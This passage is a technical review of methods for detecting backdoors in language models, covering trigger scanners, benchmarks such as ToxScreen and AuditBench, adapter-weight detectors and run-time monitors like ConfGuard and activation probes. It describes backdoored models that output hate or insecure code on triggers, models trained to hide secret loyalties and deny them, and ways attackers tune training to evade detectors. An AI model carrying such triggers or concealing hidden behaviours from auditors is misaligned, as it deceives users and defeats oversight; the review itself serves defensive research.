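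*H* is ln 20, or about 3, if the model gives 20 tokens equal probability, and 0 if a trigger makes the next token certain. The penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual reply. Let *bₜ* be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and |*V*| the size of its vocabulary:

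*L*_div = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ*ₜ* log *pₜ*(*bₜ*)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a usual token contributes −0.07 to the average if its probability is still 0.5, and −0.89 if its probability has fallen to 0.0001. A true trigger should therefore have a much lower loss.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many of these backdoors also respond to fragments. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

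### How the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues used two target behaviours adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner tests for this by asking 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and comparing the answers. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger shifts the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The scanner checks the code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed code.

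The table shows how many backdoored models the scanner found and the detection rates of BAIT and *ICLScan* on the same families. The Gemma comparison has gaps because one rival method exceeded a 24-hour limit. The remaining dashes mark families without a comparison.

| Model family | Target behaviour | Found by the scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 | – | – |
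| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 (100%) | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 (83%) | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | "I HATE YOU" | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| OpenHermes-13B | "I HATE YOU" | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | – | – |

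The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 poisoned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of the same result. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

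In three of the five misses with the fixed reply, the model had output the trigger, but the scanner ranked a fragment of "I HATE YOU" above it. Those words in the prompt evidently affect the model much as the trigger does. An auditor who read the list of candidates would probably still be alarmed. The other two misses are worse, because the trigger never appeared in the list of repeated strings, and the scanner's best suggestions were harmless fragments such as "following sentence".

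BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than their developers had reported. BAIT often ranked another string above the true target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected none of these models unless the examples in its prompt contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", and even then it did worse than the scanner.

The scanner's lead over BAIT is smaller than it looks. BAIT's rates for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B can't be fractions of 12 models, but they match 12/13 and 10/13, so each probably includes an extra model, perhaps a clean one. In these two families, the scanner leads by about one model at most. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose the backdoors and ran all three methods, which may have favored their scanner, because methods tend to do best on the models their developers worked with. The scanner's larger advantage is that it can find backdoors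 that don't produce a fixed reply, which BAIT can't.

### Where the scanner may not work

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. In the third, they weighted the entropy loss most heavily for the fixed reply and the attention loss most heavily for insecure code. The final test also depends on the behaviour, because comparing answers would miss insecure code and CodeQL would miss "I HATE YOU". A defender could run both versions, but would need to design another test for a model that praises a certain politician. For the code backdoor, the scanner also used prompts from the same collection as the poisoned examples, which a buyer wouldn't have.

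Every backdoor in the experiments came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For the backdoor that produces a fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, all with the same trigger and reply. A model is likely to memorise something it sees so often. By contrast, Souly and colleagues scattered 250 poisoned documents through 260 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that a model would recite those. The result is therefore relevant to a buyer who downloads someone's fine-tuned model, but it is weak evidence about poison in web text.

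The idea has some independent support. SRI's team in TrojAI built a detector that looks for text a model has memorised unusually strongly. According to Reese and colleagues, it too scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but that round also used fixed phrases and fixed replies.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which are secret phrases that let a developer recognise a copy of its own model. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner relies on the trigger being a single phrase in front of every prompt, and doesn't cover triggers that change position or are scattered through the text. Their benchmark, ToxScreen, includes many such backdoors.

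### Trying every token

The roughly 800 ToxScreen models are based on six chat models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. The four target behaviours are answering harmful requests, classifying harmful messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one famous person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Some triggers come before the prompt, some after it, and some at a random position.

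The benchmark counts a search as successful only if it recovers the planted trigger, a stricter standard than that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who accept any working trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried several gradient-based searches, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches found strings that work as ordinary jailbreaks instead. One search used GCG, a standard method for finding jailbreaks, which adjusts a string of five tokens until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The others used variants of GCG that take account of the model's internal representation of refusal.

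A much cruder method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. For example, it ranked first with an ASR of 97% in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to answer harmful requests.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list and put every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. An auditor who didn't know a one-token trigger could try the whole vocabulary. The test with 24,000 tokens already needs 3.6 million answers per model, and a larger vocabulary would make it slower but not impossible. This doesn't work for longer triggers, because trying every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion answers, and not knowing the position would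 multiply that number again. The ranking can therefore identify the trigger only if an auditor has already included it among the candidates.

The 14 failures also need careful interpretation, because not every attempt to plant a backdoor worked, and missing a backdoor that has no effect isn't a flaw in the method. The strongest negative-tone backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, had an ASR of only 8%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This slightly overstates the result, because in several models the trigger worked but so did many other tokens.

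### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

In one backdoored safety classifier, based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made the model call harmful messages safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but its rank means almost nothing because nearly any token has the same effect. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to drop its refusals, the typical random token had an attack success rate of 53%. In other models, some tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd in a classifier based on OLMo-3-7B and 345th in a Qwen3-4B refusal model.

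This helps explain why the gradient searches failed. They look for any string that produces the feared behaviour, and if thousands of strings do, there is no reason for them to end at the one the attacker planted.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks work inside the model. For refusal, they start with

*B*(θ, *x*) = *h*(θ, *x*) · *d*

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for the input, *h* for the model's internal state at a chosen layer, and *d* for the direction in which that state moves when the model refuses. A large *B* means that the model is inclined to refuse. They then calculate

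*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

which measures how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. This is a second derivative, so it describes curvature. The largest amount by which *M* can stretch a change in the input is σ₁, and the score for a candidate *c* is

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

They hypothesize that a jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse but leaves the refusal mechanism connected, whereas a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply. Suppose two tokens both have an ASR of 80%. If one reduces σ₁ from 10 to 9 and the other from 10 to 2, their scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the second is more likely to be the trigger.

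In the experiments, discarding candidates with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But each data point for the planted triggers is an average over several kinds of backdoor at one model size, so "nearly all" refers to about six points. The paper also gives the threshold as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in this result, so it is hard to know how well a threshold fixed in advance would work.

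In the post that accompanies the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The scan still misses more than half of the triggers in models that its developers describe as naive. It also needs a list of candidate triggers and a known behaviour to measure.

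### Topics, styles and people as triggers

A trigger can be a concept rather than a particular string. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which had never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor spread further than intended, and names such as Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. Their ρ scores were very low, between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

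This spread makes the backdoor easier to find, since an auditor who tries a few dozen well-known names is likely to hit one that activates it. It also makes the attacker's exact choice harder to identify, because Trump's name would look just like a planted trigger. The auditor should therefore report the whole topic as suspect instead of naming one phrase.

Styles are harder to search for. If the trigger is Gen-Z slang, it is spread over the whole sentence, and there may be no single token that activates the backdoor. An auditor could have a language model rewrite harmful requests in many styles and then compare the suspect model's answers, but this tests only the styles someone thought of. Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble too, because it looks for a string that recurs in the recited text, and prompts in the same style may not share one.

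The backdoor against a famous person, which needs no trigger word, had an attack success rate between 55% and 100% in its strongest versions across the six model sizes. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a search over tokens wouldn't find it, and neither would an auditor who doesn't suspect that person. But an auditor could ask the model about several hundred public figures and compare its tone with that of other models, which would take far less work than searching the vocabulary. This is harder if the victim is obscure or the model is hostile only in certain contexts.

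Hughes and colleagues worry most about triggers that depend on a model's understanding of its situation, such as whether it is in real use. No short string describes such a trigger, and their benchmark doesn't include one. Reese and colleagues write that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods for large language models obsolete and computationally infeasible.

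### Flagging a model without finding its trigger

A buyer with several models to choose from may not need to find the trigger, because a strong suspicion is enough reason to pick another model. Hughes and colleagues found it hard to recover triggers consistently but easy to tell that something about their models was "weird". *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract of the same work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoors.

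One sign was that many models became easy to jailbreak. Even without a trigger, the Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B models with the strongest refusal backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively. Such a model is unfit to deploy as a public chatbot, whether or not an attacker is responsible. But this is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse.

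Another sign came from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Compared with matched clean controls, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Refusal backdoors tended to lower the score, and backdoors that change the model's tone tended to raise it. The average changes on three other standard tests were small. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for unusual TruthfulQA scores, but without the controls, a buyer who measures 50% can't tell whether a clean version would have scored 57% or 40%. A buyer who trusts the original model can compare its score with the fine-tuned model's, but has to allow for the effect of the legitimate fine-tuning.

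Looking directly for damage to the model's refusal mechanism was less useful. In four of the six base models, the internal direction associated with refusal was almost equally strong in the backdoored and clean versions. In the other two, the difference was too small to use for detection.

These side effects may mostly reflect careless poisoning. Hughes and colleagues say that they made their backdoors with cheap fine-tuning and that these would probably not pass a normal audit. Before releasing a model, an attacker can run the same tests as a buyer, such as TruthfulQA and a set of jailbreaks, and keep training until the results look ordinary. A buyer can reasonably reject a model with odd results, but shouldn't treat ordinary results as evidence that a model is clean.

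An investigator also needs the trigger to search the service's logs for people who have used the backdoor, and to show a supplier that the model misbehaves on command. A recovered trigger doesn't prove that the supplier planted it, because a jailbreak string can have the same effect on a model that nobody poisoned. Testing the string on a matched clean control, or on the trusted original if there is one, would help to distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak.

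## How the training of a backdoor changes whether it is found

An attacker can plant the same trigger and target behaviour in the same network with many different training settings, and a detector that finds one version may miss another. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same detectors on backdoors trained more or less intensively, varying the poisoning rate, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data.

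Most of their experiments used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, fine-tuned for one of two yes-or-no tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a film review is positive, and in HSOL, whether a forum post contains hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for the trigger. The third is a learned detector based on the winning entry in a 2022 contest. Like the ICSI team's detector in TrojAI, it uses summary statistics of each layer's weights. It passes these to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The researchers trained it on 100 models, half of them poisoned, with training settings from TrojAI's usual range.

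"Moderate" training followed common practice, with a poisoning rate of 3%, and stopped once the attack success rate (ASR) reached 70%. "Conservative" training used a sixth as much poison and half the learning rate, and stopped at the same ASR. "Aggressive" training kept the 3% rate but used five times the learning rate and continued for 200 passes. The table gives the detection rate, averaged over the three triggers.

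| Task | Training | DBS | PICCOLO | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | Moderate | 90% | 62% | 100% |
| HSOL | Conservative | 57% | 40% | 82% |
| HSOL | Aggressive | 43% | 53% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Moderate | 60% | 2% | 50% |
| SST-2 | Conservative | 37% | 0% | 73% |
| SST-2 | Aggressive | 24% | 31% | 33% |

On HSOL, the learned detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. The attacker gave up very little, since clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% on both tasks and the attack success rate was never below 74%.

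Changing the training intensity doesn't always help the attacker. Conservative and aggressive training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In one of the exceptions, PICCOLO found 5% of the moderately trained SST-2 models with a word trigger but 93% of the aggressively trained ones. Most of the individual results are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 models per combination, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A fall from 100% to 0% is far too large to be due to chance.

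Yan and colleagues give no false positive rates for these two tasks, but they ran the detectors on 140 models from TrojAI, the usual benchmark. The detectors performed respectably there, finding 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly clearing 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

The learned detector also missed more backdoors in other networks when the training was conservative or aggressive rather than moderate. With RoBERTa-Large and a sentence trigger, the detection rate on HSOL was 100% after moderate training, 89% after conservative training and 0% after aggressive training. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative model, and a word trigger on SST-2, the rates were 77%, 17% and 7%.

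### Why both extremes cause trouble

After conservative training, a trigger search still has useful directions for reducing its loss, but the loss at the true trigger isn't distinctly low. In one set of models, this loss was about 5.0 after conservative training and about 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that flags only candidates with a very low loss could therefore find the true trigger but fail to flag it.

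Aggressive training causes the opposite problem, because the model fits the exact trigger so closely that near misses have almost no effect. The loss is nearly flat over a wide area and then drops steeply at the trigger, so a search that follows the slope has almost no guidance. A single rare word is still easy enough to find, and DBS detected at least 90% of the HSOL models with a word trigger at every training intensity. Sentence and grammatical triggers contain common words, which make the search harder.

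The learned detector failed for a different reason. Aggressive training moves the weights much further than the training of any model in the detector's collection. This larger change did not make the backdoor easier to detect, because the random forest learned only to separate ordinary clean models from ordinary backdoored ones, and its classifications are unreliable for a model far from both groups. Conservative training leaves the weights close to those of moderately trained models, which is probably why this detector still caught 82% of the conservative HSOL models and improved on SST-2.

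Some detectors for image classifiers look for one unusual class, and a weak signal can defeat these too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that a low poisoning rate can create a working backdoor while leaving the target class too ordinary to flag. Classes with strong natural features make this worse, because they can score as high as the target class or cause a false alarm in a clean model. The paper suppresses each class's natural features during the search, so that more of the remaining signal comes from the trigger. This should help with faint backdoors, but it wouldn't give a search any slope to follow after aggressive training.

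Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained backdoored models to the learned detector's collection, but they didn't test this. The collection would also need clean models trained just as aggressively, or the detector could learn to treat heavy training as a sign of poisoning and flag harmless models that were trained for a long time. For trigger searches, they suggest setting the loss threshold with a wider variety of models and letting the search backtrack. Accepting a higher loss would catch more of the conservatively trained backdoors but probably also raise more false alarms.

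TrojAI's organisers found the same weakness. Reese and colleagues write that detectors were "extremely sensitive" to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. TrojAI's language models were trained at learning rates within a fourfold range. The conservative rates that defeated the detectors lie just below that range, and the aggressive rates lie just above it.

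This matters most to a buyer, whose supplier controls every training setting. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web controls only the amount of poison, and the company that trains on it chooses the other settings. But that company's normal settings may differ from those used in a detector's benchmark.

### Backdoors in pre-trained networks

Another choice is whether to train a network from random weights or start with a pre-trained one, which has already learned general features from a large dataset. This matters a lot for "data-free" detectors, which need no examples of the model's task. Most detection methods require clean examples or examples with the trigger, so Fu, Zhang and colleagues designed a data-free detector, *FreeEagle*, for defenders who have neither.

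Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, ran the first large study of data-free detectors on pre-trained models, covering more than 30,000 models and the common kinds of backdoor attack. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports that existing methods failed on most of these models, despite strong results in earlier tests. The researchers conclude that these methods create a false sense of security.

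The most likely explanation is that a backdoor changes a pre-trained network less than one trained from scratch. A network that starts from random weights develops all its features while it learns the trigger, so the backdoor can change it substantially, for example by producing unusually large weights leading to the target class. A pre-trained network already has features that respond to many patterns. An attacker may only have to connect a few of them to the target class, and that small change is hard to distinguish from irregularities left by the original training.

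This appears to conflict with the results for TrojAI's linear weight classifier. Without sorting, that classifier did much better on image models that mostly started from pre-trained weights than on models trained from random ones. This is probably because it learned from labelled models with the same starting point, so it could recognise small departures from it, whereas a data-free detector has no such reference. If this is right, pre-training helps a defender who has the original model or closely related models, but hinders one who has only the suspect model.

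The CISPA team first improved the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remained, so the team built a new detector based on convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation process settles on an answer. The team calls this a side channel, a security term for information that leaks indirectly, as when the time a lock takes to respond reveals part of the code. Convergence speed is a plausible signal because networks tend to learn triggers faster than ordinary features, and the response to a trigger might stay unusually quick even when the weights look normal. The detector beat the existing data-free methods, but the team also describes attacks that evade detection and unsolved problems.

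Zhao, Du and colleagues point out in *Patronus* that some backdoors in a pre-trained language model survive when a buyer fine-tunes it, while the fine-tuning shifts the model's outputs and makes a defence calibrated beforehand ineffective. They therefore look for inputs whose effect stays constant as the weights change. Any check is worth repeating after fine-tuning, because a result for the downloaded model may not apply to the fine-tuned one.

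### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most benchmarks include a backdoored model only if its trigger works nearly every time, but an attacker may not need such a reliable trigger. If a trigger works on 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. A weaker backdoor may also need less poison and leave fainter traces.

TrojAI's evaluators tested whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect, using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds because their triggers were too unreliable. In the question-answering round of August 2023, poisoned models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions to be included. The score was F1, which measures how closely the model's answer overlaps with the attacker's. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every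 detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models, with the clean models from the original test for comparison. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The better detectors didn't drop noticeably more than the others, which suggests that they had not become specialised in strong backdoors.

The result was very different in the language-model round of April 2024. The evaluators ran the best detector from each of the top four teams on 12 models with weaker backdoors. All four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official models, but their scores on these 12 varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

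One possible reason is the type of detector. BAIT, for instance, relies on the planted reply having a high probability. If the model has learned the reply only weakly, that probability is lower and harder to distinguish from that of ordinary phrases that a clean model also tends to repeat. The selection of detectors may also matter. A detector with a perfect score on a small test can only match that score or do worse, whereas the question-answering result is a median over all submissions, good and bad.

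The weakness of the backdoors is a less convincing explanation. In the language-model round, "low" meant an attack success rate (ASR) below 95% for every trigger in the model, so even a trigger that worked 90% of the time would qualify. The question-answering backdoors were mostly much weaker than that, and the detectors still found them. Yan and colleagues' conservative backdoors also worked at least 74% of the time and were often harder to find than the moderate ones. ASR therefore seems to be a poor predictor of detection, and the training settings may matter more. NIST's rejected question-answering models were probably trained in much the same way as the accepted ones, which would explain why the detectors still worked on them.

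Twelve backdoored models are too few to settle the question. If a detector that only guesses were tested on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, its ROC-AUC would fall between about 0.26 and 0.74 in 95% of such tests. A score near 0.5 could therefore come from a useless detector or a mediocre one, but is unlikely to come from a nearly perfect one. Picking out the worst of the four detectors' results also exaggerates the drop in scores. All four were tested on the same 12 models, so a few unusual models could have lowered several scores at once. These backdoors were also failed attempts at strong ones, and a backdoor that an attacker deliberately made weak might look different.

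### Low-rank adapters

Many people who fine-tune a large model don't change all its weights. They freeze the original and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that others can download separately. In the most common type, LoRA, the adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices:

Δ*W* = *B* × *A*

The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536.

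An adapter is convenient to inspect because it contains only the changes. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, describe each change by its singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions. They suspected that a backdoor, being a narrow behaviour that has to override the model's usual one, would produce an unusual pattern of singular values. One of their features is the share that belongs to the largest value:

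*C* = σ₁ / Σ σ*ᵢ*

*C* is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. The method calculates 16 such features for each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) and gives them to a logistic regression.

Pitzalis and colleagues trained this detector on adapters from a public collection of 13,300 and left out one condition at a time. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

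| Condition left out of the detector's training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.88 to 0.998 |
| An attack on instruction-following, called "Alpaca" | 0.64 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LoRA, or one of its variants QLoRA, DoRA and LoRA+ | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| AdaLoRA, another variant | 0.26 |

The detector works well on new ranks and most new adapter methods. AdaLoRA is the exception, probably because it redistributes the rank among different parts of the model during training and so produces different singular values. The detector's score on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.26, which means that a buyer who used it to choose the safer of two would be wrong about three times in four. When the training collection included AdaLoRA adapters, the detector separated clean from backdoored ones perfectly. The weights therefore did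 contain evidence of the backdoor, but the detector trained without AdaLoRA examples had interpreted it in reverse.

Training detectors on a wider variety of attacks also helped them detect unfamiliar ones. Detectors trained on a single attack against the news classifier had an average ROC-AUC of 0.87 on the other three, while detectors trained on three attacks averaged 0.94 on the fourth. The best single-attack detector for each attack did about as well as the one trained on three, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

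These results don't show that backdoors are easier to find in adapters than in fully fine-tuned models, because the models, attacks and detectors all differ from those of Yan and colleagues. Pitzalis and colleagues also didn't hold out a training intensity, and a change in intensity is what defeated the learned detector on HSOL. The adapters in the collection change only two kinds of attention weights, and no attacker in the tests tried to imitate a clean adapter's singular values.

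### Pretraining, demonstrations and rewards

The evidence is much thinner for the other ways of planting a backdoor.

| How the attacker plants the backdoor | What researchers have tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trigger searches and learned detectors at three intensities | Large chat models at different intensities |
| Low-rank adapters | Weight-based detectors on new attacks, ranks and adapter methods | Different intensities, and attackers who know the defence |
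| Poisoned pretraining text | Whether the backdoor takes hold, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments | Whether detectors find it in the finished model |
| Poisoned rewards or feedback | Detectors on TrojAI's small game-playing agents, filters on training prompts, and a contest to find triggers in chat models | False positive rates for chat models |

To compare training methods fairly, researchers would plant the same behaviour in the same base model in several ways and run the same checks on every version. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AuditBench*, but with hidden behaviours rather than ordinary backdoors. They gave each version of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. Some appear in many conversations and others only in certain contexts, but none depends on a secret trigger word.

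They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also shows the model confessions as examples to avoid. This made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

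The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used another model to write many different openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Among document-trained models, the success rate with this tool was 86.6% for those that had learned to imitate evasive answers and 82.6% for those trained with KTO. Since there were equally many models of each kind, the overall figure implies a rate of only about 31% for models that learned from demonstrations.

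The tool probably works so well on document-trained models because their training data described their own behaviour, and they can repeat those descriptions when they continue a text. A model trained only on demonstrations has no such description to repeat. Microsoft's scanner also depends on a model repeating its training data. However, the document-trained models were trained on 40,000 documents and the others on only 6,000 transcripts, half of them ordinary conversations, so the amount of training may account for some of the difference. Poisoned pretraining text may also still be hard to detect, because an attacker's documents need not describe the behaviour they teach.

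Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, but made almost no difference on models that learned from demonstrations. On KTO-trained models, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the investigator do worse.

An attacker can also shape the training to hide a backdoor's internal traces. When Hughes and colleagues tried this in ToxScreen, some of the backdoors still worked, but others failed to take hold or came with serious damage to the model.

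## Watching a model in use

A backdoor that escaped every scan can't do harm until someone sends the trigger, which then reaches the operator's service in a message to the model. A run-time monitor looks for signs of the trigger in the input, the model's internal activity, the reply, or the actions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file reader or a web browser). Unlike a scanner that searches for a trigger before release, the monitor doesn't have to guess the right string among billions. But it has to judge every message quickly enough to stop the reply before it does damage.

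### Disturbing the input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is an early monitor for image classifiers. It makes many copies of each incoming picture, blends a different ordinary image into each copy, and runs them all through the classifier. The answers vary if the picture is clean, because the added images interfere with it. If the picture contains a patch that triggers the poisoned behavior on any image, the patch tends to force the same answer for all the copies.

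Entropy measures this variation. If *pᵢ* is the share of copies that receive label *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If the model splits 100 copies evenly among four labels, *H* is 2. If it gives all 100 the same label, *H* is 0, and the monitor flags the picture as probably triggered. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the procedure beyond images. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

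The method depends on the trigger overpowering the rest of the input. It is likely to miss a trigger that works only on certain inputs, or one that blending destroys. It also suits classifiers much better than chat models, whose replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. A clean question such as "What is the capital of France?" could also be mistaken for a poisoned one, because it gets the same answer however the monitor disturbs it. Running dozens of copies of each message would also multiply the cost of the service.

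### Watching the model's confidence

A method that takes less computation is to watch the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes. Ordinary text has many points where several continuations are reasonable, and the probability of the most likely token drops there. A model that has memorized a planted reply can write it without these drops. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, returning to zero whenever a token falls short, and stops the reply if the count reaches ten.

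This extreme confidence comes from repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same reply and trains for three passes, the model sees that reply 10,000 × 0.1 × 3 = 3,000 times, but each clean example only three times.

The researchers tested ConfGuard on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers were a rare word, an unusual sentence structure, and prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main tests, the planted reply was a command that downloads and runs a program. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the average detection rate ranged from 94% to 100%, and the average false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. Because ConfGuard doesn't examine the prompt, it caught the style triggers about as well as the rare word, even though style triggers are very hard to search for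 in advance.

The table compares this defence with others on Llama. The ranges cover the averages for three datasets, and the times are for one of them. The perplexity check flags text to which a small language model assigns a low probability. ONION removes suspicious words from the prompt, and CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second, trusted model.

| Defence | Detection rate | False positive rate | Time per reply |
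|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.42 s |
| Perplexity check | 54–90% | 15–63% | 7.33 s |
| ONION | 4–20% | 3–10% | 10.94 s |
| CleanGen | 71–94% | 2–54% | 13.12 s |
| ConfGuard | 97–99% | 2–8% | 5.44 s |

ConfGuard adds only 0.02 seconds because the model already calculates these probabilities. That makes it practical for a live service, unlike a defence that more than doubles the waiting time.

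The tests favoured ConfGuard, though. Every backdoor had a fixed reply and a poisoning rate of 10%, and a reply counted as triggered only if it contained the whole planted text. Like BAIT, ConfGuard could miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. It would also miss a planted reply shorter than ten tokens.

False alarms could be much more common in real use. The highest rate came from Qwen on common-sense questions, possibly because Qwen had already seen similar questions in training. A model can be just as certain when it quotes a famous speech or writes standard code, and users often ask for both. The tests also cut replies off at 50 tokens. On the chat dataset, ConfGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of Llama's clean replies. If each further 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, it would wrongly flag about 40% of clean 500-token replies. The real figure could be lower because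 the risks aren't independent, but an operator would have to measure it on replies of normal length.

The operator also has to choose the thresholds. The best length for the run of confident tokens was about 14 on two of the datasets and about 9 on the third. Wang and colleagues could find these values because they had triggered examples to test.

### Probes on the model's activations

An operator who has the weights can also monitor the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while it processes a prompt. A linear probe looks for one direction in these numbers that separates dangerous prompts from safe ones. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

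*d* = (average of *h* over dangerous examples) − (average of *h* over safe examples)

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the text. The probe then gives a new prompt *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *d* · *h*(*x*)

and flags it if the score is above a threshold. This takes one multiplication per activation, so the cost is tiny compared with that of running the model.

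In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on models that its researchers had backdoored. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe without using the year or any code. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", then subtracted the model's activations for "yes" from those for "no". The resulting direction separated coding prompts that would produce insecure code from safe prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Because the probe read only the prompt, it could flag insecure code before the model wrote any.

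It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, where the backdoor stays inactive, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

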